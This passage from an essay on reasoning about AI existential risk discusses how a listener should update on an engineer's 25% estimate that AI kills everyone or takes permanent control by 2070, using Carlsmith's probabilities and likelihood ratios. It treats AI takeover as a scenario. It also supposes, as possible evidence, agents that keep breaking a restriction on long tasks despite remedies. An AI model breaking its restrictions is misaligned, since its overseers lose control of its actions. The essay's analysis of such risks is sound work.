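The same engineer also says there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control by 2070. A listener who starts from Carlsmith's original six probabilities, which multiply to about 5%, would need a likelihood ratio of more than 6 to adopt her number. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the estimate only to about 6%. Experience of today's accidents helps little here. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far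 would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the future systems that people fear.

The listener should therefore ask what she has seen that makes her say 25%. Perhaps she can show that agents trained to respect a restriction keep breaking it on long tasks, and that the usual remedies fail. If other laboratories find the same thing, the listener might raise Carlsmith's probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 60%. The total would rise from 5% to 7.7%, a larger increase than her estimate alone could justify. The listener shouldn't also apply the ratio of 1.2 for her opinion, because her 25% probably already reflects those results.
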